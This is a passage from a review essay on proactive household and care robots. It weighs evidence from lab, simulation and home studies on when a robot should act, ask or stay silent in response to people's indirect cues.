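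Thirteen of 14 pairs found the password with the robot that waited to hear its name, compared with 10 of 14 with the robot that joined in. The paper reports a p-value of 0.077 for this difference, which matches a calculation that counts each person separately. But partners succeed or fail together, and counting each pair once gives a p-value of about 0.33. So the experiment provides little evidence that initiative lowered the success rate.

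A more specific sign of disruption comes from people who had used language models before, who solved the second puzzle in an average of 581 seconds with the robot that waited and 906 seconds with the one that joined in. Vitry and colleagues suggest that these people knew how to question a language model, but lost that advantage when the robot also responded to remarks meant for their partner. This is plausible, although the analysis again treats partners' times as separate results.

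The robot that joined in treated every remark as if it were addressed to the robot, so the experiment is a poor test of a robot that speaks only when it has reason to think someone is stuck. But it suggests that a home robot should not treat conversation between two people as a series of indirect cues.

### Who welcomes initiative

The escape room experiment also provides some evidence that people differ in how they respond to a robot's initiative. Introverted participants rated the robot that joined in as more competent than the one that waited, while extroverted participants rated the waiting robot as more intelligent and more likeable. People new to robots found the robot that joined in more competent and felt less discomfort with it, while those with experience rated the waiting robot as more intelligent.

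Vitry and colleagues think people who feel unsure in a situation welcome a robot that leads, whereas confident people prefer one that answers when they need it. But some groups were very small, with only eight of the people new to robots working with the robot that joined in. The study also compared so many traits, puzzles and rating scales that some differences will be significant by chance.

The solving times do not show a consistent pattern either. Introverts solved the second puzzle faster with the robot that waited (611 seconds versus 841), but the fourth faster with the one that joined in (469 seconds versus 795). The result for the fourth puzzle may be misleading because slow pairs could run out of time before solving it. Vitry and colleagues give this explanation for a similar result among people who had used language models.

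These findings make it harder to choose a robot's initial settings. Xu and colleagues recommend cautious defaults that change with the family's feedback, and Baraglia and colleagues suggest increasing initiative as the robot learns what someone prefers. But if Vitry and colleagues are right, newcomers may want more initiative at first than they will later. A robot could accommodate both views by offering newcomers more information and suggestions while limiting its physical actions, since people who have never lived with a robot cannot yet predict how it will move.

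### What people do in the assistant's place

A 2024 Wizard of Oz experiment on a smart-home voice assistant suggests that people can object to an assistant acting without asking even when it is very perceptive. Six people each spent about two and a half hours in a furnished studio flat, where they cooked, exercised or watched television. For each participant, a hidden design student played the assistant. The student watched through cameras, spoke through a smart speaker and could control the lights, blinds, television, music and a robot vacuum cleaner.

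The operators made 180 remarks on their own initiative, often while the person was busy. About 36% came during the person's main activity, 21% during a conversation with the assistant, 18% after an activity ended, and only 9% while the person was idle. The remarks averaged 30 per person, or one every five minutes, yet nobody reported feeling annoyed or disturbed.

However, no operator ever changed a device without asking first. When one man's guitar was hard to hear over the background music, his operator offered to turn the music down. He said he wanted exactly that, but would not have wanted the assistant to do it without permission. A woman who had started a film felt the same about an offer to turn off her music.

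The researchers had asked the operators to respect users' agency, which probably encouraged them to ask. The users' own comments are better evidence, and they don't fit the decision model as it stands. The model counts harm only when help is unwanted, but the guitarist objected to an unprompted action whose result he wanted. One way to include this is to subtract a further penalty, c, for taking the decision away from the person. Acting without asking then scores

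pB − (1 − p)H − c

and beats asking only when (1 − p)H + c is less than q, the burden of the question. If c is at least as large as q, the robot should ask however sure it is, provided that there is time and the answer is reliable.

This penalty may help explain why people in the tray experiment were so much more relaxed about the robot taking initiative. The researchers had told them that the robot would decide when and how to help, so its actions did not overrule a decision they expected to make. In the flat, by contrast, people saw the music as theirs to control. Standing permission for an action would bring c close to zero for that action, because the person has already decided.

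The experiment also shows that a refusal can mean several things. One woman declined the assistant's offer to turn off a television she was not watching, but later said she would like it to keep making such offers. Counting every refused offer as a false intervention would make the assistant look more intrusive than its users found it. This reasoning does not apply to completed physical actions, because the person may have to undo them.

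### Watching a robot and being in the room with it

People who choose responses in a video have little at stake. In Kraus's newspaper scene, the character says aloud that he has not finished reading, so the researchers expected viewers to refuse help. Yet 65% of those who saw the waiting robot asked it for help. Kraus and colleagues suggest that people change their intentions more readily when they feel in control. Viewers may also have asked for help to see what the robot would do, since the newspaper was not theirs.

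Kraus and colleagues defend their method by citing a comparison of online and laboratory studies that supports evaluating robots online. They also report good ratings for acceptance and trust from a small study in which people met a proactive version of Kurt. That makes it less likely that the videos gave a wholly false impression, but it does not establish whether people in the same room as the robot would choose the same degree of initiative, particularly when it is noisy or comes close.

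Even the experiments with a robot in the room involved little physical risk. The PR2 moved objects on a table, the escape-room robot mainly provided information, and the robot in the family study drove over to film or connect a call. None of these experiments compared different degrees of initiative in touching a person. People's enthusiasm for unprompted help with a tray is therefore almost no evidence of whether they would accept a robot touching their arm unprompted.

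### An afternoon compared with months

The in-person experiments lasted between 45 minutes and a few hours, including the instructions. People may tolerate a lot from a new machine over such a short time. If the operators in the smart-home flat had kept up their pace, someone at home for 14 waking hours would have heard almost 170 unrequested remarks a day, and might not have welcomed them after the first 30.

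Opinions changed even within Kraus's 20-minute study. Trust in the robot that always acted rose between the newspaper scene and the end, by which time it had also thrown away the empty bottle. Over the same period, viewers came to see the robot that always waited as less competent. A rating at the end of a short session may therefore depend heavily on whether the last situation was a good one for taking the initiative.

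After months of living with a robot, people might want less initiative from it because they tire of its suggestions, or more because it has learned which ones they always accept. If someone has said yes to having the breakfast dishes cleared 30 mornings in a row, a simple estimate that starts with no assumption about their preference gives p of about 0.97 for the next morning. The most useful question for the robot to ask then is whether it may clear the dishes every morning until told to stop. This interrupts the person once more, but it leaves the decision with them, and if they say yes, the robot no longer needs to ask every day.

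## Tests on recorded video and in simulated homes

A robot that offers to clear the breakfast dishes each morning has to detect when breakfast is over, and the room often gives better evidence of that than the person does. Indirect cues include an empty bowl pushed aside, or a phone still on the table when its owner puts on a coat. The meaning of these cues depends on the household's routine, which takes weeks to observe. Few researchers can leave an experimental robot in someone's home for that long, so many use recorded or simulated behaviour instead. An offline test scores a robot's choices against a fixed record of what people did. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated person reacts to what the robot does. A method can score well offline and still create more work than it saves once people react to it.

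### Predicting which objects people will need

*Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) introduced HOMER, a dataset of simulated household routines. Its creators crowdsourced daily schedules and step-by-step scripts for 22 activities, such as taking medication and washing dishes, and combined them into 60 days of behaviour for each of five households.

In HOMER, each household does an activity in only one way. Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, added variations to make HOMER+, in which, for example, the same person sometimes eats cereal and sometimes oatmeal. Their method, SLaTe-PRO, tracks objects around the home and estimates which ones the person will move next, and where. The robot then moves those objects first, for example by setting out a bowl before breakfast.

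They scored the method with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the robot's moves that were right, and recall is the share of the person's moves that the robot anticipated. If a person would make 100 moves and the robot makes 50, of which 30 are right, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.3, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.4. F1 treats a wrong move and a missed one as equally bad, whereas an action threshold depends on how much worse one is than the other.

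SLaTe-PRO scored 0.52 from object movements alone and 0.57 when it also had labels for the person's current activity, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method. Letting it ask a limited number of questions a day, such as whether the person would have cereal, raised the score to 0.60.

Its performance was 26% lower on activities that people did irregularly. Patel and colleagues found that the data contained no clues to some of these choices, so the robot could only guess. This is probably partly because of how they built the dataset. A real person may choose oatmeal because the morning is cold, but a robot can't use the weather to predict a simulated person's breakfast if it is picked at random.

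### A simulated person who reacts

In September 2026, Patel and Chernova tested SLaTe-PRO and a newer method, STREAK, in a closed loop. They ran the routines of three HOMER+ households in VirtualHome, a simulator of domestic activities. Because they had each person's plan for the day, they knew what would have happened without the robot.

The robot was tested with two simulated users. The scripted user follows the plan, skips any move the robot has already made, and fetches an object from wherever the robot left it. The other user relies on a language model, GPT-4o mini, whenever the robot departs from the plan. Based on the day's history and the person's planned moves for the next two hours, the model selects whether the user leaves the object, puts it back or carries it to where the person needs it. In one sample prompt, the robot has moved a laptop to the sofa, although the person is about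 to use it at the desk.

Besides F1, the researchers reported two measures, both as percentages of the moves the person would have made alone:

- Net actions saved is the number of moves the robot spared the person, minus the extra moves the person made to undo its mistakes.
- Perturbed actions are moves the person still had to make, but from the wrong place because the robot had moved the object.

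With the language-model user, SLaTe-PRO's F1 fell from 0.634 offline to 0.216, and STREAK's fell from 0.677 to 0.002. The table gives the other results, including those for GAP (Patel and Chernova's own method) and an "oracle" that is given every future move and acts one time step ahead.

| Method | Net saved, scripted user | Perturbed, scripted user | Net saved, language-model user | Perturbed, language-model user |
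|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | 48.3% | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Language model alone | 19.5% | 25.2% | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | 30.8% | 10.1% | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Oracle | 51.3% | 8.8% | 44.4% | 8.2% |

One sample day in the paper contains 68 moves. At these rates, STREAK would add about 109 moves to that day, while GAP would save 12 and disturb eight. Patel and Chernova limited STREAK to two actions per time step with this user, and it might have done even worse without that limit. F1 doesn't reflect the extra work STREAK creates, because a robot that does nothing, and so creates none, scores 0, almost the same as STREAK.

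The fall in F1 also overstates how much the methods deteriorated. Even the oracle scored only 0.617 with the language-model user, less than either earlier method scored offline, because it cannot help with moves that follow one another too quickly. A score of 0.6 is therefore close to the maximum in closed-loop tests but not offline. The net savings are better evidence that the earlier methods failed.

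Those savings depend heavily on the simulated user. STREAK saved 20.3% of moves with the scripted user. That user never puts an object back just because the robot misplaced it, so net savings cannot fall below zero. The language-model user can undo every mistake. Real people probably differ in how much they put back, and Patel and Chernova say studies with real users should check the language model's choices.

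### How mistakes feed on themselves

If the robot puts the cereal bowl in the sink before breakfast, the kitchen is in a state that the training data did not contain, so the robot's next prediction is less reliable. If the robot acts on another wrong prediction, the kitchen becomes even less like the training data. The person may put the bowl back, which adds a move that isn't part of their routine. Every five days, the system retrains on everything that happened, including its own mistakes and the person's repairs. Because SLaTe-PRO and STREAK predict the person's moves and make them first, they can end up learning from disorder they caused.

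Patel and Chernova model the decline with an error rate that rises by a fixed amount after each mistake. If the rate starts at 10% and each mistake adds one percentage point, then after 90 mistakes the robot is wrong at every step. The first ten of those mistakes take about 72 steps on average, and the last ten take about 11. The error rate never falls in this model, so the model shows how a collapse can happen but does not prove that every robot will collapse.

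The researchers also separated the effect of acting from the effect of retraining on those actions. In one test with the scripted user, the robot only watched until the final five days, so its training data contained none of its own actions. SLaTe-PRO's F1 was 0.345 in this test, compared with 0.264 when it had retrained on its own interventions. Most of the drop from the offline score therefore appeared even without the robot's actions in the training data. STREAK, by contrast, did better after retraining on its own actions, saving 20.3% of moves compared with 0.4% after only watching.

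Patel and Chernova tested removing rejected actions from the training data as a possible way out of the loop. With the scripted user, net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points and perturbed actions rose by 19.1. They suggest that a robot trained this way is unprepared for homes that contain its own mistakes.

### How GAP chooses what to move

GAP stands for grounding, anticipation and planning. Instead of predicting the next move directly, it first works out what the person is trying to do:

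1. A language model reads the log of moved objects, groups the moves into activities such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast", and keeps a list of these goals. It can add, merge or rename them as it sees more days.
2. For each goal, the system builds a map of the moves the person usually makes, with their order and timing.
3. During the day, it keeps 1,000 competing guesses about what the person is doing and reweights them after each move.
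4. A separate model predicts which goal will come next and when it will start.
5. A planner proposes moves for the current and coming goals. It favours moves that the person has accepted before, and avoids those that come too early or skip a necessary step.

If the person carries a bowl to the table at 8:10, for example, breakfast becomes the most likely goal. In the map for breakfast, milk usually comes next, so the robot can fetch it. If the person puts the milk back, the system lowers its estimate of how likely they are to want it and becomes less likely to try again that day. A breakfast in which the robot brings the milk still counts as breakfast, so the robot's help does not disrupt GAP's predictions as it does those of the earlier methods.

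GAP's planner learns how early it may act on each kind of move. It waits longer after the person reverses a move and acts earlier after a success. The two adjustments are set so that about one placement in three fails, which reflects a judgement about how many mistakes people should tolerate. That rate might be acceptable for bowls, but a designer should choose a much lower one for medicines or reading glasses.

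With the language-model user, 62% of GAP's moves for a current goal were right, compared with 53% of its moves for a future goal. With the scripted user, 80% and 64% were right. Preparing for a future goal is harder because the robot must predict the goal as well as the moves. About a quarter of GAP's moves with the language-model user were for future goals, so roughly four in ten of all its moves with that user were wrong. The example values for fetching a glass gave an action threshold of 0.5 for a robot that could ask first, which GAP cannot do, and the 53% average for future goals is only slightly above that threshold.

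Whether its 17.7% saving benefits anyone depends on how much trouble a perturbed move causes. If looking for a misplaced object takes as much extra effort as one and a half ordinary moves, the perturbed moves, at 11.7%, cancel the saving. The oracle would still save effort overall until each perturbed move added more work than five ordinary ones. Patel and Chernova therefore report the two measures separately.

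### Deciding when to respond to live events

Routines are little help when a pot boils over or someone suddenly slumps on a sofa. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) describes ProAgent, a system that monitors live video for moments when it should step in. A small timing model decides four to five times a second whether to respond or stay silent. When it decides to respond, a larger model chooses whom to address and what to say, or which device to operate. The timing model can keep processing video while the larger one composes a reply.

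Yang and colleagues trained the timing model on 20,258 videos. They used each complete video to mark when a response would have been useful, but gave the model only what had happened up to each decision. They then tested ProAgent on 200 other videos, mostly to see whether its responses began within periods that annotators had marked. Responses outside those periods counted as unmatched. ProAgent had a stated objective in one condition, such as explaining what a white car was doing, and only a general role in the other, such as helping a driver understand the traffic.

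| System | F1, stated objective | Unmatched per minute | F1, general role | Unmatched per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 42.43% | 0.04 | 33.45% | 0.18 |
| Same response model, timing model before training | 30.49% | 0.70 | 28.72% | 0.62 |
| Claude | 36.16% | 2.05 | 27.91% | 1.53 |
| LiveStar | 34.16% | 9.71 | 31.98% | 7.65 |
| Dispider | 10.16% | 0.90 | 1.09% | 0.05 |

The second row is the fairest comparison because only the timing model's training differs. That training raised F1 and greatly reduced unmatched responses. The comparison with Claude is harder to interpret because Claude took about 14.6 seconds to begin a reply, including network delays, while ProAgent took just over one second. Claude may therefore have identified some moments correctly but responded too late.

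F1 should be reported with a false-trigger rate, as the results for LiveStar, an earlier video assistant, show. In the general-role condition, LiveStar's F1 was only 1.47 percentage points below ProAgent's, but LiveStar made more than 40 times as many unmatched responses. Dispider made even fewer unmatched responses than ProAgent, mainly because it hardly ever responded at the right time.

ProAgent's own errors were probably mostly missed needs. With so few unmatched responses, its F1 of 42% suggests it stayed silent during more than half of the marked periods. But on a separate benchmark that specified what to wait for, its timing model responded too early in 71 of 250 cases and missed only 26. Acting too early can be worse than speaking too early, because an early remark may still be useful, while a robot that clears a plate too early takes away someone's food.

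### From a minute of video to a day at home

Over a 16-hour day, 0.04 unmatched responses per minute would add up to about 38, and 0.18 per minute to about 173. The higher figure is more relevant because a home robot would usually have a general role rather than a stated objective. The operators in the smart-home flat spoke at a similar rate without annoying anyone, although only for a couple of hours. People might tolerate that many brief remarks if most were useful, but they would find 173 unwanted physical actions a day unbearable.

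A real day could produce far fewer false triggers. Yang and colleagues picked videos that suited the roles they had written, and these videos contain events worth describing, whereas a person at home may read or sleep for hours. If false triggers occur only when something is happening, and nothing happens for 90% of the day, the 173 would fall to about 17.

A system could also do worse over a day at home than the videos suggest, because moments that call for a response may be rarer there. In the training data, 47% of the timing model's decisions were to respond, counting decisions to continue a response already under way. Suppose that when 47% of moments call for a response, some piece of evidence raises the probability to 90%. If only one moment in a thousand calls for a response at home, the same evidence raises it to only about 1%. ProAgent's low false-trigger rate suggests that it had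 learned to hold back to some extent, but only a test with long uneventful periods can show whether it holds back enough.

It is also unclear how many of the unmatched responses were mistakes. The annotations covered only the answers to one question per video, so a warning about something else counted as unmatched even if the person would have welcomed it. Conversely, a response could match a marked period without anyone wanting it, because no one in the videos could answer the system.

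### ProAgent on a robot

The 60 trials with a small robot, Reachy Mini, come closer to physical help. Yang and colleagues divided them equally among guidance during an activity, warnings about errors or risks, and interaction with people who might need something. On average, ProAgent responded within 1.3 to 2.0 seconds of the ideal moment. Its completion scores, which measure how many of the required events happened correctly, were 0.910 for guidance (the best competing score was 0.821), 0.893 for warnings (0.827) and 0.849 for interaction (0.676).

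Every trial required a response, so these scores don't measure how often the robot would bother someone who was fine. Also, many of the responses were spoken, and success at warning a person is only weak evidence that the robot could take hold of them.

Four separate recordings include cues that matter for care. In one, a person sits down holding their lower leg, and in another, a person slumps back onto a sofa. In both cases, the robot approaches and stays nearby. Yang and colleagues treat the causes as uncertain and note that approaching does not show that the robot helped. Approaching is a sensible first step when the person is free to wave the robot away, since it makes asking a question easier and commits the robot to little. In a third recording, a person who is leaving comes back for a forgotten phone. A reminder is enough here, so the robot doesn't need to handle the phone.

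### A robot that remembers one person's breakfast

ProAgent has no memory of what a particular person usually wants. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm such a memory for a morning routine at a desk. The person eats cereal, works on a laptop, wipes their mouth and leaves. The robot can bring the cereal and milk, put them and the bowl away, and throw out the used wipe.

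The memory divides the routine into phases, such as preparing the meal and eating it. Each phase contains rules that link a cue to an action, such as bringing the milk when the person pours the cereal. Once a second, a vision-language model looks at recent images and the memory, then selects a task or does nothing. At the end of the day, the model reviews the video and revises the memory.

The phases help because the same cue can mean different things in different phases. Someone holding a bowl may be about to need milk or may already be eating. A simpler memory without phases repeatedly led to instructions to bring milk during the meal, after the person had already poured it.

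The model's instructions also forbid the robot to move an object that the person is holding or touching until they put it down. This restriction also affects what the robot learns. For its rule about putting away the cereal, the model rejected the moment when the person was still holding the bag and chose the moment when they reached for the milk.

The rule is a good minimum for any robot that tidies around people, because pulling an object from someone's hand could hurt them. But it does not protect things that people have put down and still want, like the newspaper in Kraus's videos. The rule is also only a written instruction to a model that can misread an image. A home robot should enforce it separately from the model, for example by stopping when it detects resistance.

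Lee and colleagues tested the memory offline on recordings, each about three to five minutes long, of one person over five days. Averaged over the six tasks, the robot recognised 19% of the seconds that called for help on the first day and 62% on the fifth. Its delay in choosing the right task fell from about five seconds to one. But it became worse at leaving the person alone. When no help was appropriate, it chose to do nothing in 90% of the seconds on the first day and only 74% on the fifth. That amounts to about 31 seconds of wrong choices in a recording of just over three minutes, though several consecutive seconds may belong to one mistake.

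The instructions for revising the memory, which include "err on the side of MORE rules, not fewer", probably contributed to this. If the person does something that the robot had a rule for, the model is supposed to usually assume that the rule was too strict and add another cue to it. A person who puts the milk away because they prefer to do it themselves therefore makes the robot more likely to do it next time. The person can override this by giving explicit feedback. Lee and colleagues note that asking would often be right in ambiguous cases, but their robot cannot ask.

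A memory of old habits can also mislead. When the person switched from cereal to a routine with vitamins, the old memory initially did worse than no memory. After one daily revision, it did as well as a memory built from scratch. In a home, the first day of a new routine could come just after a hospital stay or a change of medication, when a wrong guess about the routine matters more.

The arm could fail at a task even when that task was the right choice. In separate trials, it completed 41 of 60 tasks, but brought the milk in only three of ten attempts.

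### What a simulated person cannot show

Patel and Chernova simulate the user with a language model instructed to move objects with as little effort as possible. The simulated user detects the robot's mistakes immediately, so the simulation leaves out the time a person might later spend searching for misplaced glasses. Every ordinary move counts as the same amount of work, and repeated mistakes count no more than the first. The simulation can therefore count the work a robot creates but cannot measure annoyance.

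Other simulators make the people or the robot more realistic. *PACT* (2026) uses simulated people with different personality profiles to test, over several days, when a robot should ask or act. In *ProPerSim* (2025), a simulated user lives with an assistant that makes unprompted recommendations. *Ludi0.1* (2026) gives a simulated robot the same camera views and controls as its real counterpart, but the user follows a script. In all three, the designers or their models determine how a person reacts. A simulated user who gets irritated after five interruptions is useful for comparing robots, but researchers still need data from real people to set that threshold.

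Fear and injury are even harder to simulate. In Patel and Chernova's test, the robot's actions only change where objects are. A robot that fetches the milk gets credit for saving someone a move even if it would have startled them or blocked their way as they stood up. A test on recorded video can't show whether the robot's approach would make someone lose their balance, because the people were filmed without it.

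The simulated people also keep nearly the same goals however long they live with the robot. Real people may stop setting the table because the robot does it, or start keeping their glasses in a pocket so that the robot cannot tidy them away. Someone recovering from a stroke may need to practise reaching for a bowl, but a robot that always fetches it would score well on net actions saved.

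## Evidence from real homes, interviews and surveys

Few robots have acted on indirect cues in ordinary homes, and most of those only spoke. The trials are small, but they record how people respond to unrequested help over days or months among their own belongings. Real people can also do things that no simulated user does, such as taking a tablet upstairs to get away from the robot. Interviews and surveys cover a wider range of robot actions, though most respondents have never lived with a robot.

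### A dementia-care robot in New Hampshire

A team at the University of New Hampshire (UNH) has developed a robot that prompts people with dementia in their homes. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes a pilot with five families, with each trial lasting about six months. The robot uses its cameras and motion and door sensors around the home to recognise people and what they are doing. The time of day, an activity or the person's location can trigger a prompt.

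The team adapts these triggers to each household. One man got a reminder to go for a walk with his wife when the temperature rose above 65°F (18°C). Another family needed an alert at night because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed.

For *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, O'Brien (2026) visited a couple who live with a care robot. Brian Marquis has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash, and his wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. Several times a day, the robot rolls out of the hallway and asks whether he wants to exercise now. If he says yes, it plays an exercise video. It also reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine. It prompts him to wash only after he enters the bathroom.

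Walking into a bathroom is weak evidence that someone wants to be told to wash. The rule that triggers this prompt still works because the household decided in advance how the robot would respond, and because the robot only speaks. A care protocol on the couple's wall lists the prompts, much like a written standing permission. Brian says that the robot "set me free almost", and Brenda can now go shopping without worrying about leaving him. But Brenda had written to the laboratory to ask about robots, so the couple's enthusiasm may not be typical.

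The robot's physical help is much more limited. The model in their home, Stretch 4, is a wheeled pole with a gripper that can fetch a water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. But in the demonstration pictured in O'Brien's article, an engineer was operating the robot that brought a drink. The services on the couple's wall are all prompts and instructions, and neither article describes the robot steadying or lifting anyone. When the man with the hip fracture starts to get up, the system can raise an alarm, but a person has to reach the bed in time.

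The most informative result came from a participant who had liked the idea of a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive. According to Jing Wang, the project's nursing researcher, he felt that he already knew he could do this and did not need reminding. When he agreed to the reminder, he could not foresee what hearing it every day would be like. In a study lasting one afternoon, he would probably have seemed satisfied. His case is also a good reason to ask users after a few weeks whether a standing permission still holds, since not everyone will complain unasked.

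### Whether the robot ensures compliance

In September 2026, after a series of home tests, UNH (2026) stated that the robot "ensures that care recipients comply" with its prompts. The statement includes no method or figures. It probably means that the system checks whether the person has done what it asked and follows up if not. It can't be literally true, because a robot that talks and plays videos has no way to make anyone swallow a pill.

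UNH outlined a procedure of this kind when it announced the project's $2.8 million grant:

1. A sensor beside the pill bottle registers that nobody has moved the bottle when a dose is due.
2. The robot gives a spoken reminder.
3. If the person does not respond, the robot tries a few more times.
4. If that fails, it alerts a caregiver elsewhere, who can step in.

This was a plan, and the later accounts do not confirm that the robots in people's homes follow it. The plan is sensible for medicines, but the sensor detects only the bottle, so it cannot confirm that someone swallowed a pill. Someone might pick up the bottle and forget why, or take the dose from a weekly pill box that has no sensor. *Remindful* (2026) argues that reminder systems should preserve such uncertainty and leave the interpretation to caregivers. A message that the bottle has not moved since eight o'clock would do this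 better than one reporting a missed dose.

Results from another robot make guaranteed compliance look even less plausible. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) had a robot lead daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of mental activities, for nine people with dementia. Over one week at home, the participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, and family members often helped to start them. Akinrintoyo and Salomons consider this better than usual for caregiver-led sessions. A therapy session takes more effort than taking a pill, so UNH's robot could well achieve a higher rate, but the university would need to publish that rate.

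Even a high compliance rate would need to be compared with what people do without the robot. Suppose a man remembers his medicine on 85 days out of 100 without a robot and takes it on 90 with one. His compliance is 90%, but the robot has added only five doses. A compliance rate also counts every refusal as a failure, even when the robot suggests lunch to someone who has already eaten. Nor does compliance show that a reminder is welcome, since the man with the shoes could have followed his every day and still come to resent it.

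UNH reports that participants found the robot reliable and easy to use, and that it reduced the stress of caregiving. This is encouraging, but the university does not say how many people said this or what the others thought. Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, told Sanborn that the robot was still a research prototype maintained by graduate students. The team planned a larger randomised trial, which could provide the missing comparison if it also measures how often people without the robot take their medicine.

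### Hobbit and the appeal of help that often failed

About a decade ago, a European project placed Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm, in the homes of 18 older people for three weeks each. They lived alone in Austria, Greece or Sweden, and their average age was about 80. The researchers set no schedule of tasks, so people used the robot as they liked. It could patrol the home to check on its user, call for help after a fall, and pick things up from the floor so the user wouldn't trip over them.

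Picking up objects was the feature people liked most, although it worked without difficulty on only 18% of the 372 days. Their confidence about avoiding falls did not measurably improve. Their praise is good evidence that people want this help, but it does not show that they received much of it. Because the arm was so unreliable, the trials also provide little evidence of how people would react to a robot that competently tidied the floor every day without asking.

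Users set their own reminders, sometimes with help. The researchers thought this control mattered because a reminder to drink that is fun in a short test becomes unwelcome when it keeps coming back. They also recommended a physical cancel button that would let a person stop the robot without walking over to it. Someone with poor balance would need such a button most.

### Reminders in family homes

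Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Robots for Families*, left a wheeled robot called Temi with eight families for four days. Temi had a screen and could speak, but it had no arms. Each family helped decide when, where and to whom the robot should give a reminder, and what it should see before doing so. Families preferred short time windows because they wanted to limit both missed needs, where the robot misses the right moment, and false interventions, where it speaks at an irrelevant one.

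For one family, the robot was meant to suggest that two children do their homework separately if it found them working together. It drove to the dining table and took a picture. A fast detector found two people, so the system sent the picture to a vision-language model, which confirmed that they were children doing homework, and the robot made its suggestion. Their mother recalled one evening when they had been sitting side by side, grumpy and arguing, and she thought the reminder was very accurate.

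Of the robots' 77 reminders, 49 were triggered by what the camera saw and 28 appeared when someone checked the screen. The 49 unprompted reminders amount to about one and a half per family per day, compared with one every five minutes from the hidden operators in the smart-home flat. The families' tolerance is therefore weak evidence about how people would feel about a more talkative robot.

Three of the reminders went wrong in different ways:

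- A closed door led the robot to overestimate the mess in a playroom, and it told a girl to tidy a room that was already quite tidy.
- It mistook a daughter for her mother and gave her the mother's reminder.
- It warned a boy about his screen time while he was reading a book with a friend.

The boy laughed and told the robot that he was reading, and it asked him which book. A physical robot could make the same errors with worse results. If it mistook the daughter for the mother while delivering medicine, it could give the child the wrong tablets. Xu and colleagues give these cases as examples and do not count all the errors, so three out of 49 is not an error rate.

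Missed reminders were harder to notice. In four homes, the robot failed to dock with its charger and the battery ran out before anyone realised. For several nights, one family ate dinner on the patio, where the robot could not remind them to put away their phones. A robot may be silent because it has detected no need for help or because it has stopped working, and someone who relies on it to detect a fall has to be able to tell which.

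The children also knew that the robot could not make them obey. One said that it "won't hit me... unless it tells my parents". Another, possibly to escape reminders about screen time, took his iPad to his bedroom instead of using it in the living room as usual. A robot that monitored only the living room would have recorded less screen time and might have wrongly counted the drop as success.

Other children responded better to the robot than to their parents. One boy admitted he would not have looked up his reminders himself, but found it useful when the robot delivered them. However, parents had much of the say over what the robot should enforce, and the interviews include less from the children than from the adults. The families had expressed interest in such research beforehand, and most were white and had above-average incomes. Several families said four days was too short to judge the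 effect on their routines.

### Whether reactions reveal an unwanted action

The boy with the book corrected the robot in words. If people's faces and movements reliably showed a reaction to mistakes, a robot could use them to learn that it had done too much. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (*Signal or 'Noise'*, 2026) tested part of this idea with a robot arm that made coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks. The robot made both planned errors, such as brewing without a cup in place, and unplanned ones.

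Customers reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. They first reacted after an average of 18.81 seconds. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, almost twice the average, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average a lot. Many people may have reacted within a few seconds.

The 97.67% figure means that researchers watching the video could find a reaction to nearly every error. To detect errors from reactions, however, a robot needs an estimate of how often a reaction indicates an error. Many of the same behaviours also appeared when nothing had gone wrong.

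| Behaviour | Seen in reaction to an error (share of 43 errors) | Seen at other times (share of 39 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

The comparison is rough because the columns cover different lengths of time, but it suggests that a smile gives the robot almost no information, while a grimace is strong evidence of a problem. Still, a robot that acted only after a grimace would miss about four in five errors.

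Someone who lives alone may give a robot even fewer cues. Customers in groups discussed what had gone wrong and offered extra information about 96% of the errors, compared with 15% for customers on their own. Groups spoke an average of 69 sentences per visit, while lone customers spoke three. Three of the seven people who came back paid less attention on later visits, looking at their phones or walking away while the robot worked. Someone who has lived with a robot for months may likewise not be watching when it makes a mistake.

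Unwanted help can also be harder to detect from people's reactions than a botched coffee. The customers had ordered a drink, so they knew what to expect and could see when something went wrong. Someone who doesn't see the robot tidy away their glasses has nothing to react to at the time, and others may say thank you out of politeness, as Dustin did. So the absence of a reaction should not count as approval.

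Reactions are more useful as a reason to stop. If a person grimaces or freezes as the robot reaches for a plate, pausing to ask does little harm. An average delay of 19 seconds would be far too long for a robot that touches people, because even at 10 centimetres a second it would move almost two metres in that time.

### What older people say they want from a robot

Before the Hobbit trials, the project surveyed 113 older people about what a home robot should do. Not everyone answered every question.

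| What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|
| The robot should search for and find things | 87% |
| It should pick things up from the floor | 86% |
| I would feel safe because it could call for help | 86% |
| It should fetch things | 79% |
| It should remind me of appointments or calls | 78% |
| It should do only what I ask | 73% |
| It should be active at night | 62% |

Some of these answers seem to conflict. Given how many people chose each answer, at least 52 must have wanted both a robot that reminds them of appointments and one that does only what they ask. These wishes are compatible if a reminder someone has set counts as something they asked for. On this reading, people did not object to a robot that starts moving or speaking by itself, as long as they had chosen the occasion.

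They also had to imagine the services they were choosing among. *Older users' acceptance of an assistive robot* (Beer, Prakash and colleagues, 2017) compared people's answers before and after they met a real robot. Twelve people aged 68 to 79 watched a PR2 robot deliver medicine, learn to use a light switch and tidy a table in a laboratory built as a home. Both times, they said whether they would prefer help from a person or a robot with each of 58 tasks, assuming the robot could do them as well as a person.

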